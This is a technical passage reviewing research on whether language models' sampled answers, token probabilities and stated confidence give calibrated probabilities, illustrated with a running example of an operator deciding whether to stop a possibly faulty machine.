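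Sampling requires one call per draw, and the settings can distort the shares. Suppose the answer is a single token, the model gives "faulty" 0.2 and "sound" 0.8, and the operator stops the machine when "faulty" exceeds a threshold of 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 reduces "faulty" to 6%, as in the earlier two-token example, so the operator runs a machine that should stop. At 0.7 the share is about 12%. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) draws five replies at 0.7, which also limits the shares to multiples of 20%, too coarse for a threshold of 0.1. Truncated sampling can remove an answer altogether. A common form, top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. If that total is 0.75, "sound" reaches it alone, and the model never returns "faulty".

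Raising the temperature won't reliably restore a spread the model lacks. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. In some cases the top two scores differed by 14, which makes the leading token about a million times as probable as the next. To get 70–30 from that gap, the temperature would have to be $14/\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 17$, but the service allowed at most 2. To choose the temperature, a user would also need to know the right split already.

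### Searching for answers instead of drawing them

When answers are short, plain sampling keeps returning the same texts. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten replies to each of 2,000 trivia questions and found that 30–50% were duplicates when the answer had two to four tokens. They instead use beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps only the $M$ most probable after each token. This produces $M$ different texts with known probabilities, which they rescale to add up to 1. When the question is who sang "Thriller", their example shows two of five random draws (40%) naming Michael Jackson, while beam search finds "Michael Jackson" and "M. Jackson" with a combined probability of 58%.

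Beam search has no sampling noise, but it ignores every text outside the $M$ it keeps. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that beam search with ten texts is more accurate than ten random draws whenever those texts hold more than $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{10})$ = 84.2% of the probability, which was true for 22.7% of their questions. The rule doesn't hold in general, because its derivation replaces the actual sampling error with the largest possible one. For example, if the ten texts hold 85% of the probability and all mean "sound", while the other 15% all report a fault, beam search gives the fault a probability of 0. Its squared error is then 0.0225, while ten random draws have a mean squared error of 0.15 × 0.85/10 = 0.013. Beam search is therefore risky for an operator with a threshold of 0.1, because it can miss an improbable answer that matters to the decision.

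In experiments on six question sets and six models of four to eight billion parameters, the method still made nearly every uncertainty score tested better at picking out poor answers. For one Llama model, a measure of this ability, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.505 to 0.543. This reflects only whether the answers are ranked correctly, not whether the uncertainty is calibrated. The method needs token probabilities, and its advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more.

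Park and Cho sample replies at random but steer each new reply away from the meanings of earlier ones. To correct for the steering, they weight each reply by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the steered procedure.

### Asking for stated probabilities

The third way, asking the model to write out the numbers, needs no special access, and one call can return a whole distribution. A model asked how much people trust vaccines, with four options from "a lot" to "not at all", might write [0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05]. The prompt has to specify whether the numbers are shares of people or the probabilities of an event. If it asks for the confidence in each option separately, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) does, nothing forces the numbers to add up to 1.

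Models tend to state their confidence in round, high numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues (2024) that stated confidence is mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly a multiple of 5. If the model calls a machine sound, such an answer would put the probability of a fault at 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20%, so rounding alone could move it across the operator's threshold. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. Small models can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of three to nine billion parameters, when asked simply for a percentage, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

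Stated confidence may also not reflect information the model has. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in models' internal activations that tracked whether an answer was correct, and another, almost unrelated, that tracked the model's stated confidence.

A model samples a stated distribution as text, so the distribution varies between calls. Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B for the probabilities of 300 destinations for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. The first reply included 19 destinations and twenty replies together included 32, though the most probable ones stabilised quickly. This stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because Llama models of different sizes agreed on the five most probable destinations in fewer than 13% of cases.

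A model can also express probabilities in words, as in a report that says a bearing "will probably last the month". Band and colleagues (2024) call a text linguistically calibrated if the forecasts that readers make from it are calibrated. For example, of the machines to which readers assign a 20% chance of a fault, 20% should be faulty. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Band and colleagues train models to write long texts whose expressions of uncertainty support decisions. Under this definition, calibration depends on the readers. If engineers take "probably" to mean 60% and managers take it to mean 90%, the same report may be calibrated for only one group.

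### Sampled frequencies against stated probabilities

When the target is a spread of human opinion or behaviour, stated probabilities do better in most comparisons. Jang and colleagues measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. On five artificial targets, GPT-4o's draws were 0.52 from the target on average, and its stated distributions were 0.03 from it. The prompt contained the target, which made the test easy for the stated distributions.

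Their survey test was harder. GPT-4o answered 100 questions from American opinion polls as each of 100 described people, and the resulting distributions were an average distance of 0.46 from the poll results. When the model was instead asked once to state the distribution of answers, the distance was 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate, their distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the sampled answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise found that most general-purpose models matched human distributions more closely when asked to state them than when sampled repeatedly.

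The difference in spread can be very large. Huang and colleagues asked the Llama model 300 times at temperature 1 to name one destination from Indianapolis. It named Chicago O'Hare in 97% of the draws and Chicago Midway in the rest. One stated distribution, by contrast, covered about 34 destinations. They didn't compare either result with actual travellers, so the wider distribution isn't necessarily more accurate.

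The evidence is mixed on whether stated confidence or token probabilities better estimate the probability that a particular answer is right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* notes that stated confidence can outperform token probabilities in instruction-tuned models, but that broad evaluations find no method that is always best. Dixon compared the two on 200 short market commentaries, which the model had to classify as showing appetite for risk, aversion to it, a mixture, or too little information. Probabilities computed from phrases gave the right class 88.5% of the time and stated probabilities 81.5%, with a 95% interval for the difference of 1 to 13 percentage points. Dixon's study is a single-author preprint with one set of labels.

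### The presentation of the evidence

All three methods measure a model's response to one particular prompt. The right probability of a fault depends on the readings and shouldn't change if the operator lists them in a different order. Dixon therefore treats the presentation as part of the measuring instrument. The user fixes the instructions, the order of the evidence and the permitted phrases in advance, then tests whether the result stays the same when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter and shifts when the evidence changes.

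Dixon ran this test on two small OpenAI models, using artificial cases with exactly known probabilities and a correction fitted on separate cases. Paraphrasing the prompt left the result within a preset margin in 94% of trials for one model and 100% for the other. Moving the evidence before the definitions of the states, without changing the content, lowered those rates to 71% and 81%. Contradictory evidence moved the estimates in the right direction at least 95% of the time. The tests of wording and order covered only 24 cases per model.

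Repeating an identical prompt reveals little of this error, since variation between repetitions made up less than 2% of the total squared error in the same experiments. Before the correction, the entropy of the phrase probabilities had no correlation with the entropy of the true distribution, but afterwards the correlation was 0.74.

Users can also deliberately vary how they present a question and pool the draws. Jang and colleagues randomised the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description, which reduced the distance between the model's answers and the poll results from 0.46 to 0.36. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had little or no effect. Almost any added spread would bring a collapsed distribution closer to a varied target, but the pooled answers also reproduced the gaps between Democrats and Republicans more closely, with the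 correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. The pooled result is an average over 36 versions of the prompt, so an operator who pools draws this way has to test the pooled forecast and then keep using the same mix of versions.

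## Testing the distribution where the right one is known

To check forecasts of machine faults, the operator needs records of which machines were faulty. But for some prompts, we know the right distribution in advance. The prompt may describe a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, or repeat a question that pollsters have already asked thousands of people. We can then compare the model's distribution directly with the known one.

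### Recognising a coin and imitating one

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, could recognise coin flips from a given distribution and also produce them. For each of eleven probabilities from 0 to 1, a Python program generated 100 flips, recorded as ones and zeros. The researchers showed the model each set and asked, for each of the eleven probabilities, whether the flips came from a coin with that probability. The model was good at rejecting the wrong probabilities, but it also wrongly rejected a few of the right ones. The researchers attributed these errors to chance variation in the flips.

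They then had the model produce the flips itself, one per request, and repeated the recognition test on those flips. The flips contained too many ones, and the model now often failed to match them to the intended probability, except at 0 and 1, where the flips involve no randomness. Xiao and colleagues call this the knowledge–sampling gap.

To measure the gap, they requested 100 flips for each of 101 probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and added up the errors:

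$$\text{STVD} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} |\tilde p_i - p_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability in the prompt and $\tilde p_i$ is the share of ones among the flips. When the prompt mentioned only the probability of a one, the sum was 25.36, an average error of 25 percentage points. It fell to 12.50 when the prompt gave both probabilities. Averaged over four prompt wordings, it was 19.81. A perfect sampler would score about 3, because 100 flips rarely match the probability exactly.

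The same wording also worked best for GPT-4.1-nano, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 did best with prompts that mentioned only one of the probabilities. Longer reasoning before the answer did not consistently improve results across models. The researchers used each service's default sampling settings, so part of the error may come from those settings rather than from the model's own probabilities.

### Verbalized rejection sampling

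Rejection sampling is a standard way to turn draws from an easy distribution into draws from another one. Xiao and colleagues adapted it to language models under the name verbalized rejection sampling. Suppose the target is a coin that gives a one 20% of the time:

1. A program flips a fair coin, which gives a one or a zero with equal probability.
2. The program writes a prompt that describes the target, the fair coin and the result of the flip, and asks the model whether to accept this result.
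3. The model reasons in writing and answers T for "accept" or F for "reject".
4. The program keeps an accepted result and discards a rejected one. It then flips again, until it has enough results.

The results follow the target exactly if the model accepts a result $x$ with probability

$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}, \qquad M = \max_x \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $P$ is the target and $Q$ the fair coin. In the example, $M$ is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The model should therefore accept every zero and 0.2/(1.6 × 0.5) = 25% of the ones. Out of 100 flips, the program would keep 50 zeros and 12.5 ones on average, and 12.5/62.5 is 20%.

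It may seem odd that this helps, since accepting a quarter of the ones is itself a random choice of the kind the model makes badly. But the same error now does less damage. If the model accepts 30% of the ones instead of 25%, the share of ones among the kept results is 15/65, or 23%. An error of five percentage points has shrunk to three. Xiao and colleagues prove a general bound. If the model always accepts the result it should always accept, and its acceptance probability for the other result, $\hat x$, is off by at most $c$, then

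$$|\tilde p - p| \le \frac{Q(\hat x)\,M c}{1 - Q(\hat x)\,M c}$$

With $c$ = 0.05, the bound in the example is about 0.042.

For Llama, the method reduced the average score from 19.81 to 6.08. When the researchers used the new prompt with the proposal fixed at one, which removed the outside randomness, the score was 11.86. The prompt therefore accounted for part of the improvement, and the program's coin for the rest. It is unclear why the prompt helps. The model often miscalculated the acceptance probability by leaving out $M$, but when the researchers told it to include $M$, the score with the fixed proposal rose to 18.45.

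The method only works if the prompt already contains the target probability, so it can make a simulated coin more accurate, but an operator can't use it to estimate how likely a fault is.

### A thousand requests or one list

A larger study, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026), tested eleven models, including the more recent GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. These ranged from a 70–30 coin to the bell curve and distributions with frequent extreme values. Each model produced 1,000 numbers per distribution in a single reply, and another 1,000 through separate requests. The temperature was 1, with no truncation. A model passed if a statistical test found no significant difference, at the 1% level, between its numbers and the target distribution.

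When the models wrote a list, GPT-4o did best, passing on six of the 15 distributions, and the median model passed on one. With separate requests, only one of the eleven models, Llama 4 Scout, passed on any distribution, and that was the 70–30 coin. Seven of the models missed the target share for that coin by 0.29 to 0.32, about the error of a model that always names the likelier side. These errors were large, although a test with 1,000 draws can also detect deviations too small to affect most decisions.

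A model does better with a list because it can take into account the numbers it has already written, which also means the entries aren't independent draws. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found lists of digits that repeated every ten values. When they ran the list prompt many times, the first entries from those lists didn't follow the target distribution. A list can have the right proportions without showing how the model would answer a single request, so it can't replace separate draws for estimating the answer distribution.

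The same weakness affects ordinary writing tasks. Zhao, Du and Wang had models write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, one per request, with instructions to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-4o put 46.8% of the correct answers under B and 5.5% under D. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green in descriptions of people where seven coat colours should have been equally common.

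### Converting a supplied random number

Gu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, took 1,024 independent draws from each of several Qwen3 and Gemini models for three targets: a random digit, a random number between 0 and 1, and a number drawn from a bell curve. Every model failed on every target. The highest p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁴², so a sampler that followed the target distribution would almost never deviate as much. Neither varying the temperature between 0 and 2 nor changing the truncation helped.

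Some preferences came from the order of the options. Models tended to choose "up" from the list "left, right, up, down, fire". When the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front, the models tended to choose "left" and "right", which were now in the middle.

The researchers then put a random number into the prompt and asked the model to use it. In one example, Qwen3-32B received the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. It multiplied 0.639 by 7, got 4.48, which is in the fifth of seven equal intervals, and answered "purple", the fifth colour. With this help, Qwen3 models of four billion parameters or more passed the test for random digits, and those of eight billion or more also passed the test for the bell curve. The models could work out what the target required and do the arithmetic, but they couldn't make their own next-token probabilities follow the target.

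A model can also write and run a program that generates random numbers. Such a program starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same results. The models' code usually set no seed, and the software that ran it appeared to start every run from the same one, so the draws hardly varied. Telling the model to take the seed from the current time solved the problem for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction.

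For models with downloadable weights, Gu and colleagues switched off written reasoning and read the probabilities of the digits directly. The pretrained version of OLMo 3 7B gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%, while the post-trained version gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. This suggests that much of the bias arises in post-training, as one might expect when developers reward each reply on its own.

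Some decisions require a random action. Gu and colleagues describe a security agent that inspects one of four servers at each request, while an attacker who has studied its habits attacks the server it inspects least. If $p_i$ is the probability that the agent inspects server $i$, the attack succeeds with probability $1 - \min_i p_i$. The agent does best by inspecting each server with equal probability, which limits the attacker's success rate to 75%. The prompt told the models to do this, yet the attacker would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is therefore better to have a program draw the random action.

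### What a coin test tells the operator

Failing a coin test is not enough reason to reject a model as a forecaster. The test measures whether the model's draws match a probability stated in the prompt. Calibration about facts depends on how often machines with a given forecast turn out to be faulty, and a model could have learned such regularities from text without being able to simulate coin flips.

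Suppose a model always answers "heads" for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time but, given vibration data from machines, assigns "faulty" a probability of 40% for noisy machines and 0% for quiet ones, which match the actual fault rates. The operator can rely on these probabilities for inspections even though the model failed the coin test. Another model might pass the coin test but be unable to predict faults from vibration data.

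The coin test does matter when the prompt contains frequencies that the draws should reflect. Suppose the prompt states that 20% of machines of this type are faulty and asks for the condition of one picked at random. If the model answers "sound" every time, the share of faults is zero, and an operator who acted on that share would run the machine even though 20% is above the threshold of 0.1. Nobody needs a model for this case, but it is an easy way to check one. If the model samples faithfully, the share of faults in 1,000 draws will be between about 17.5% and 22.5% in 95% of trials.

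### Spectrum Tuning

Where people disagree, the target is the distribution of their answers. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) assembled Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks with target distributions, drawn from over 40 sources, and used part of it to train models. Some tasks record how different people answered, for example in opinion surveys or when rating chatbot replies. Others contain interchangeable texts (such as poems of one form), random draws from a numerical distribution, or problems that require reasoning under uncertainty. In many of the survey tasks, all the answers come from one person, and the model has to infer that person's views from the first few answers.

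Every task is a series of examples, usually preceded by a description. Each example has an output and, in some tasks, an input. In a survey, the input is a question and the output is the answer someone gave. For training, a program picks a task, shuffles its examples and joins them into a single text that starts with the description. It leaves out the description 20% of the time. The model predicts every token of the text, but the program computes the loss only on the outputs and the markers that end them. When there is no description, it also skips the first output, which the model would have little basis for predicting. The program adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss and goes through the data once.

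The loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This rewards the right distribution and not merely the right favourite. If 20% of the outputs for some task are "faulty" and the model gives that answer a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.2\,\ln q - 0.8\,\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q$ = 0.2. Repeated passes through the data could spoil this, because the model could memorise individual outputs. The first output in a text teaches the model to match the description. Later outputs teach it to adjust its distribution to the examples it has seen.

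Sorensen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B in this way, starting from the pretrained weights. They compared the resulting models with the pretrained models and the developers' post-trained versions.

### Matching surveys

The comparison used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{R(a)} + \tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\log\frac{Q(a)}{R(a)}, \qquad R = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

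The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. When they have no answer in common, it reaches its maximum, which is 1 with logarithms to base 2 and about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

The seven test datasets came from sources not used in training. For each question, the model received a description of the setting but no examples. The researchers read off the probability of every permitted answer, rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and compared them with the target. The table gives the results for two of the datasets; lower values are better. GlobalOQA consists of questions about opinions around the world. The urn task is to draw at random from a described urn, so its target is exact.

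| Dataset | Model | Pretrained | Post-trained | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOQA | Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOQA | Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| GlobalOQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Urn | Gemma 3 12B | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |
| Urn | Qwen3 14B | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.051 |
| Urn | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.124 | 0.086 | 0.032 |

Post-training increased the divergence in 20 of the 21 comparisons between models and datasets, and nearly tripled it for Gemma on GlobalOQA. The exception was the urn task, where post-trained Llama did better than pretrained Llama, although Sorensen and colleagues write that post-trained models diverge more than pretrained ones on all tasks. Spectrum Tuning improved on the pretrained model in ten comparisons, made no significant difference in ten and did worse in one.

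These figures make the pretrained models look somewhat better than they are, because rescaling ignores the probability given to texts that weren't permitted answers. Pretrained models put only about half of their probability on the permitted answers, while Spectrum-tuned models put more than 90% on them.

The training data mattered as well as the method. Averaged over models and datasets, training on a small set of tasks with one correct answer led to a divergence of 0.111, while an equally small sample of Spectrum Suite led to 0.086. The full training set lowered it to 0.069. Starting from the post-trained weights also led to 0.069, down from 0.228, so post-training doesn't permanently prevent a model from matching these distributions. On standard tests with one correct answer, the tuned models generally do worse than the developers' post-trained versions and about as well as the pretrained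 models.

A low divergence doesn't guarantee a good decision. If 20% of machines are faulty and a model gives "faulty" a probability of zero, the divergence is only 0.075 with natural logarithms, or 0.108 with base 2. That is close to the tuned Gemma's average on GlobalOQA, but an operator who relied on the model would run every machine. For a particular decision, it is more useful to check the error in the probability that the decision depends on.

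A good match with a survey is also weak evidence that a model's probabilities are calibrated about facts. A model that matches a survey can give a falsehood far too much probability, as in the flat-Earth example, or a real possibility too little. Suppose every engineer surveyed judges a type of machine to be sound, but 20% of those machines are faulty. A model that matched the survey would give "faulty" zero probability, and an operator who relied on it would run all the machines. A test on GlobalOQA therefore shows only whether a model can stand in for a population of respondents.

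### Changing the distribution with new information

A forecaster should also change its distribution when the prompt contains new evidence. Sorensen and colleagues use the term "in-context steerability" for a model's ability to depart from its prior expectations and follow that evidence. In one of their tests, the model sees some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and has to predict the next answer.

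Across Spectrum Suite, post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in seven. Post-training didn't generally impair the models' use of examples. On tests of general ability, which have one correct answer, accuracy rose in eight of 24 comparisons and fell in two.

Accuracy alone understates how much post-training harmed Gemma's predictions. On the World Values Survey task, the pretrained model predicted 42.1% of answers correctly and the post-trained version 40.4%, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.015 to 0.223. After Spectrum Tuning, the accuracy was 42.6% and the calibration error 0.006. The three models are similarly accurate, but the post-trained model's probabilities would be much less useful for weighing losses.

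Because developers' post-training combines many goals, such comparisons can't isolate what causes the loss. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) therefore trained models towards one side of a disagreement. They used questions about everyday decisions with two options, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They did twelve training runs for each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, one for each side of six such differences.

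Early in the first pass through the data, the models already preferred the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt was neutral, which the researchers call default collapse. An explicit instruction could still get a model to choose the other side at that stage, but such instructions increasingly failed with more training. The researchers found both effects with supervised training on fixed answers and with two methods that train on preferences. In each case they counted the option with the higher probability as the model's answer, so the results show which side it favoured but not how much its sampled answers would vary on a given question.

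A model might fail to follow the instruction because it can no longer tell which option fits, or it might fail even though it can tell. Dierking and colleagues tested this by asking the models to identify the option that expressed a given view. This ability declined at about the same rate as the ability to follow instructions, and few of the failures occurred on questions where the model still recognised both sides. The failure with coins was different, because Llama could recognise the right distribution but couldn't draw from it.

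Brief further training on recognition questions restored both abilities in Llama, from near zero to over 90%. The model still largely kept its trained preference under neutral prompts. The recognition questions were worded like the steering instructions, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar prompts.

Dierking and colleagues also propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses how often each view should appear and training penalises departures from that target. In their analysis of a single prompt, the best compromise gives view $s$ a probability of

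$$p^*(s) \propto p_R(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $p_R$ is the distribution that training on rewards alone would produce, $q$ is the developer's target, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the target. If rewards alone would lead to a 99–1 split and the target is 50–50, an $\alpha$ of one half gives about 91–9.

Estimating the distribution for every prompt would take too many draws, so the method compares the target with the model's replies to all relevant prompts together. In two preliminary experiments, it moved the overall mix of views closer to the target. But a model can reach a 50–50 mix by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, in which case repeated samples from any single question would all give the same view.

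## Testing the distribution against correct answers and later events

Coin flips and surveys have known distributions, but a machine described in an inspection report is either faulty or sound. The operator therefore has to test the model's calibration over many cases. The correct answers can come from an answer key or, for forecasts, from events that happened after the model's training.

### Drawing a reliability diagram

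In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues ran this test on many models. For each question, they drew 50 replies at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the most common answer as the model's prediction and its share of the replies as the model's confidence, then checked the prediction against the answer key.

The simplest way to compare confidence with accuracy is to sort the questions into bins. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions gives these results:

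| Confidence | Questions | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 100 | 30% | 32% |
| 40–60% | 200 | 50% | 48% |
| 60–80% | 300 | 70% | 60% |
| 80–100% | 400 | 95% | 85% |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. This model is overconfident by ten percentage points in each of the two upper bins. Its expected calibration error is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.076. The two-point gaps in the lower bins could easily be due to chance, since the share of correct answers among 100 such questions has a standard error of nearly five percentage points.

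Too few draws can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and each is right half the time. If a test draws five answers and picks the more frequent one, that answer's share of the draws averages 69%, even though it is right only half the time. With 50 draws, the average share is still 56%.

Even with only two states, the operator should plot the share of "fault" as well as checking the top answer, because the top-answer check can miss errors. Suppose the top answer has a share of 92% for each of 200 machines. For 100 of them it is "sound", and it is right 85% of the time. For the other 100 it is "fault", and it is right 99% of the time. The top answer is right 92% of the time overall, so the model passes that check. But for the first 100 machines, the operator relies on a forecast of an 8% chance of a fault, although 15% are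 faulty.

### Why next-token training can calibrate answers

Pretraining scores a model on single tokens and never groups texts by meaning, so it isn't obvious why the shares of its answers would be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation.

Suppose that on questions where the top answer has a probability of 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. We could multiply the probability of every text that gives the top answer by 6/7 and that of every other text by 4/3. The top answer would then have 60% and the others 40%. The training loss, the negative logarithm of the actual text's probability, would rise by ln(7/6) = 0.154 when the top answer is right and fall by ln(4/3) = 0.288 when it is wrong. The average change is

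$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 = -0.023$$

so the miscalibrated model could have had a lower loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the top answer's probability is calibrated exactly when no reweighting of this kind lowers the loss.

Training looks for ways to lower the loss, so a pretrained model should have few errors left that it could easily have removed. This step is an assumption with only partial theoretical support. Whether a model can easily remove a calibration error depends on what it can foresee. It can't rescale whole texts directly, only the probabilities of next tokens. In the example, the new probability of token $v$ would be

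$$P'(v) \propto P(v)\left[\tfrac{6}{7}\,g(v) + \tfrac{4}{3}\,(1-g(v))\right]$$

where $g(v)$ is the probability that a reply continuing with $v$ will end up giving the top answer. The model therefore needs an estimate of $g$ at every step, starting with the first token. It doesn't have to know the correct answer, only how likely it is to give each answer itself. That is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but hard for a long calculation, where the model usually can't tell what result it will reach until it has done the steps.

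The theory therefore predicts calibration for pretrained models that answer directly, but not for models that reason before answering or for models trained on rewards or preferences, which have a different objective. It also covers only the top answer. To calibrate the whole distribution, a model would have to learn far more kinds of reweighting than is plausible, so the theory gives less assurance about a 5% chance of a fault than about a top answer with 70% probability.

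### The evidence from 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. Two of the four datasets contain maths problems, grade-school level in GSM8K and mostly competition level in OpenMathInstruct-2. The other two, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions. Each prompt included five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in maths, step-by-step reasoning.

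Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. A model with low accuracy can still be calibrated if its sampled answers vary widely on the questions it tends to get wrong.

Earlier findings were similar for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Nakkiran and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) as evidence that pretrained models' token probabilities are often calibrated and that training on human feedback often makes calibration worse.

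Many post-trained models were miscalibrated in the new tests, usually because they were overconfident. To see which kind of training was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was only pretrained, and the second was also trained on example replies. The third had both kinds of training, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred reply in each pair. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since training on example replies uses the same loss as pretraining. However, the comparison covered only one family of small models.

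A further experiment tested whether calibration depends on how well a model can predict its own answers. The researchers sampled 50 replies to each GSM8K question from pretrained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and kept only the final answers. They then trained a small set of added weights to produce those answers directly from the question, without intermediate reasoning. The better this worked on new questions, the better calibrated the original model was. The method needs no answer key, so it could warn of poor calibration before anyone knows the outcomes, but the researchers tried it on only one dataset.

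The theory assumes that questions are similar to the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect exceptions such as TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Vibration readings from an unusual machine might be another.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Pretrained models became underconfident on both maths datasets when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, but its share was well below 100%. Suppose a solution takes eight steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. About 0.95⁸ = 66% of the draws then reach the right answer, while the others make different mistakes and reach different wrong answers. The right answer is therefore the most common one for nearly every question, so a most common answer with a share of 66% is right almost 100% of the time. The share correctly estimates how often a single draw is right, but it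 understates the probability that the most common answer is right.

This can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose the operator asks whether a machine's load, calculated from several readings, exceeds a safe limit. If arithmetic mistakes make 20% of the draws indicate an overload, the operator stops the machine, even though the other 80% are almost certainly right. There is no standard correction, because the distribution can be either underconfident or overconfident. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

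Developers now train many models to reason at length before every answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three such open models on 17 tasks. It compared the most common answer's share of the sampled answers with the average confidence the model stated for that answer. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking.

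| Field | Share, 8 draws | Stated confidence, 8 draws | Average of both, 2 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 79.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Science and engineering | 75.5 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 71.3 | 72.6 | 74.9 |

Averaging the two signals over two draws worked better than using either one with eight. Using fewer draws saves compute, since each draw from a reasoning model can run to thousands of tokens. Stated confidence generally ranked answers better than the share did, but in law the share ranked them better (66.8 against 59.4).

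AUROC measures only how well the scores rank answers. Halving every score would leave it unchanged but could move a forecast across the operator's threshold. Del and colleagues chose AUROC because neither signal is reliable as a probability. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that agreement among the draws tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but isn't itself the probability that an answer is correct.

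Del and colleagues tested models from 2025 with at most about 30 billion parameters, and the largest model Nakkiran and colleagues tested has 72 billion. These two sets of results don't settle whether the draws of current frontier models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, are calibrated.

### Long texts and simulated scenarios

A user who wants more than a short answer might have a model write a thousand stories about a machine's next month and count how many end in a breakdown. This works only if the model's probabilities stay accurate over a long text.

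One way to check is to compare how unpredictable the model's own texts are with how unpredictable it finds human ones. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[-\ln P(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P^*}[-\ln P(y)]$$

$P$ is the model's distribution and $P^*$ is the distribution of human text. The left-hand side is the model's entropy and the right-hand side is its log loss. The same comparison works for a single fault forecast. A forecast of 20% has an entropy of 0.50, and if 20% of the machines are faulty, the log loss is also 0.50. The log loss rises to 0.78 if 40% are faulty, which means the forecast was overconfident, and falls to 0.36 if only 10% are faulty, which means it was underconfident. Since the test compares averages, errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

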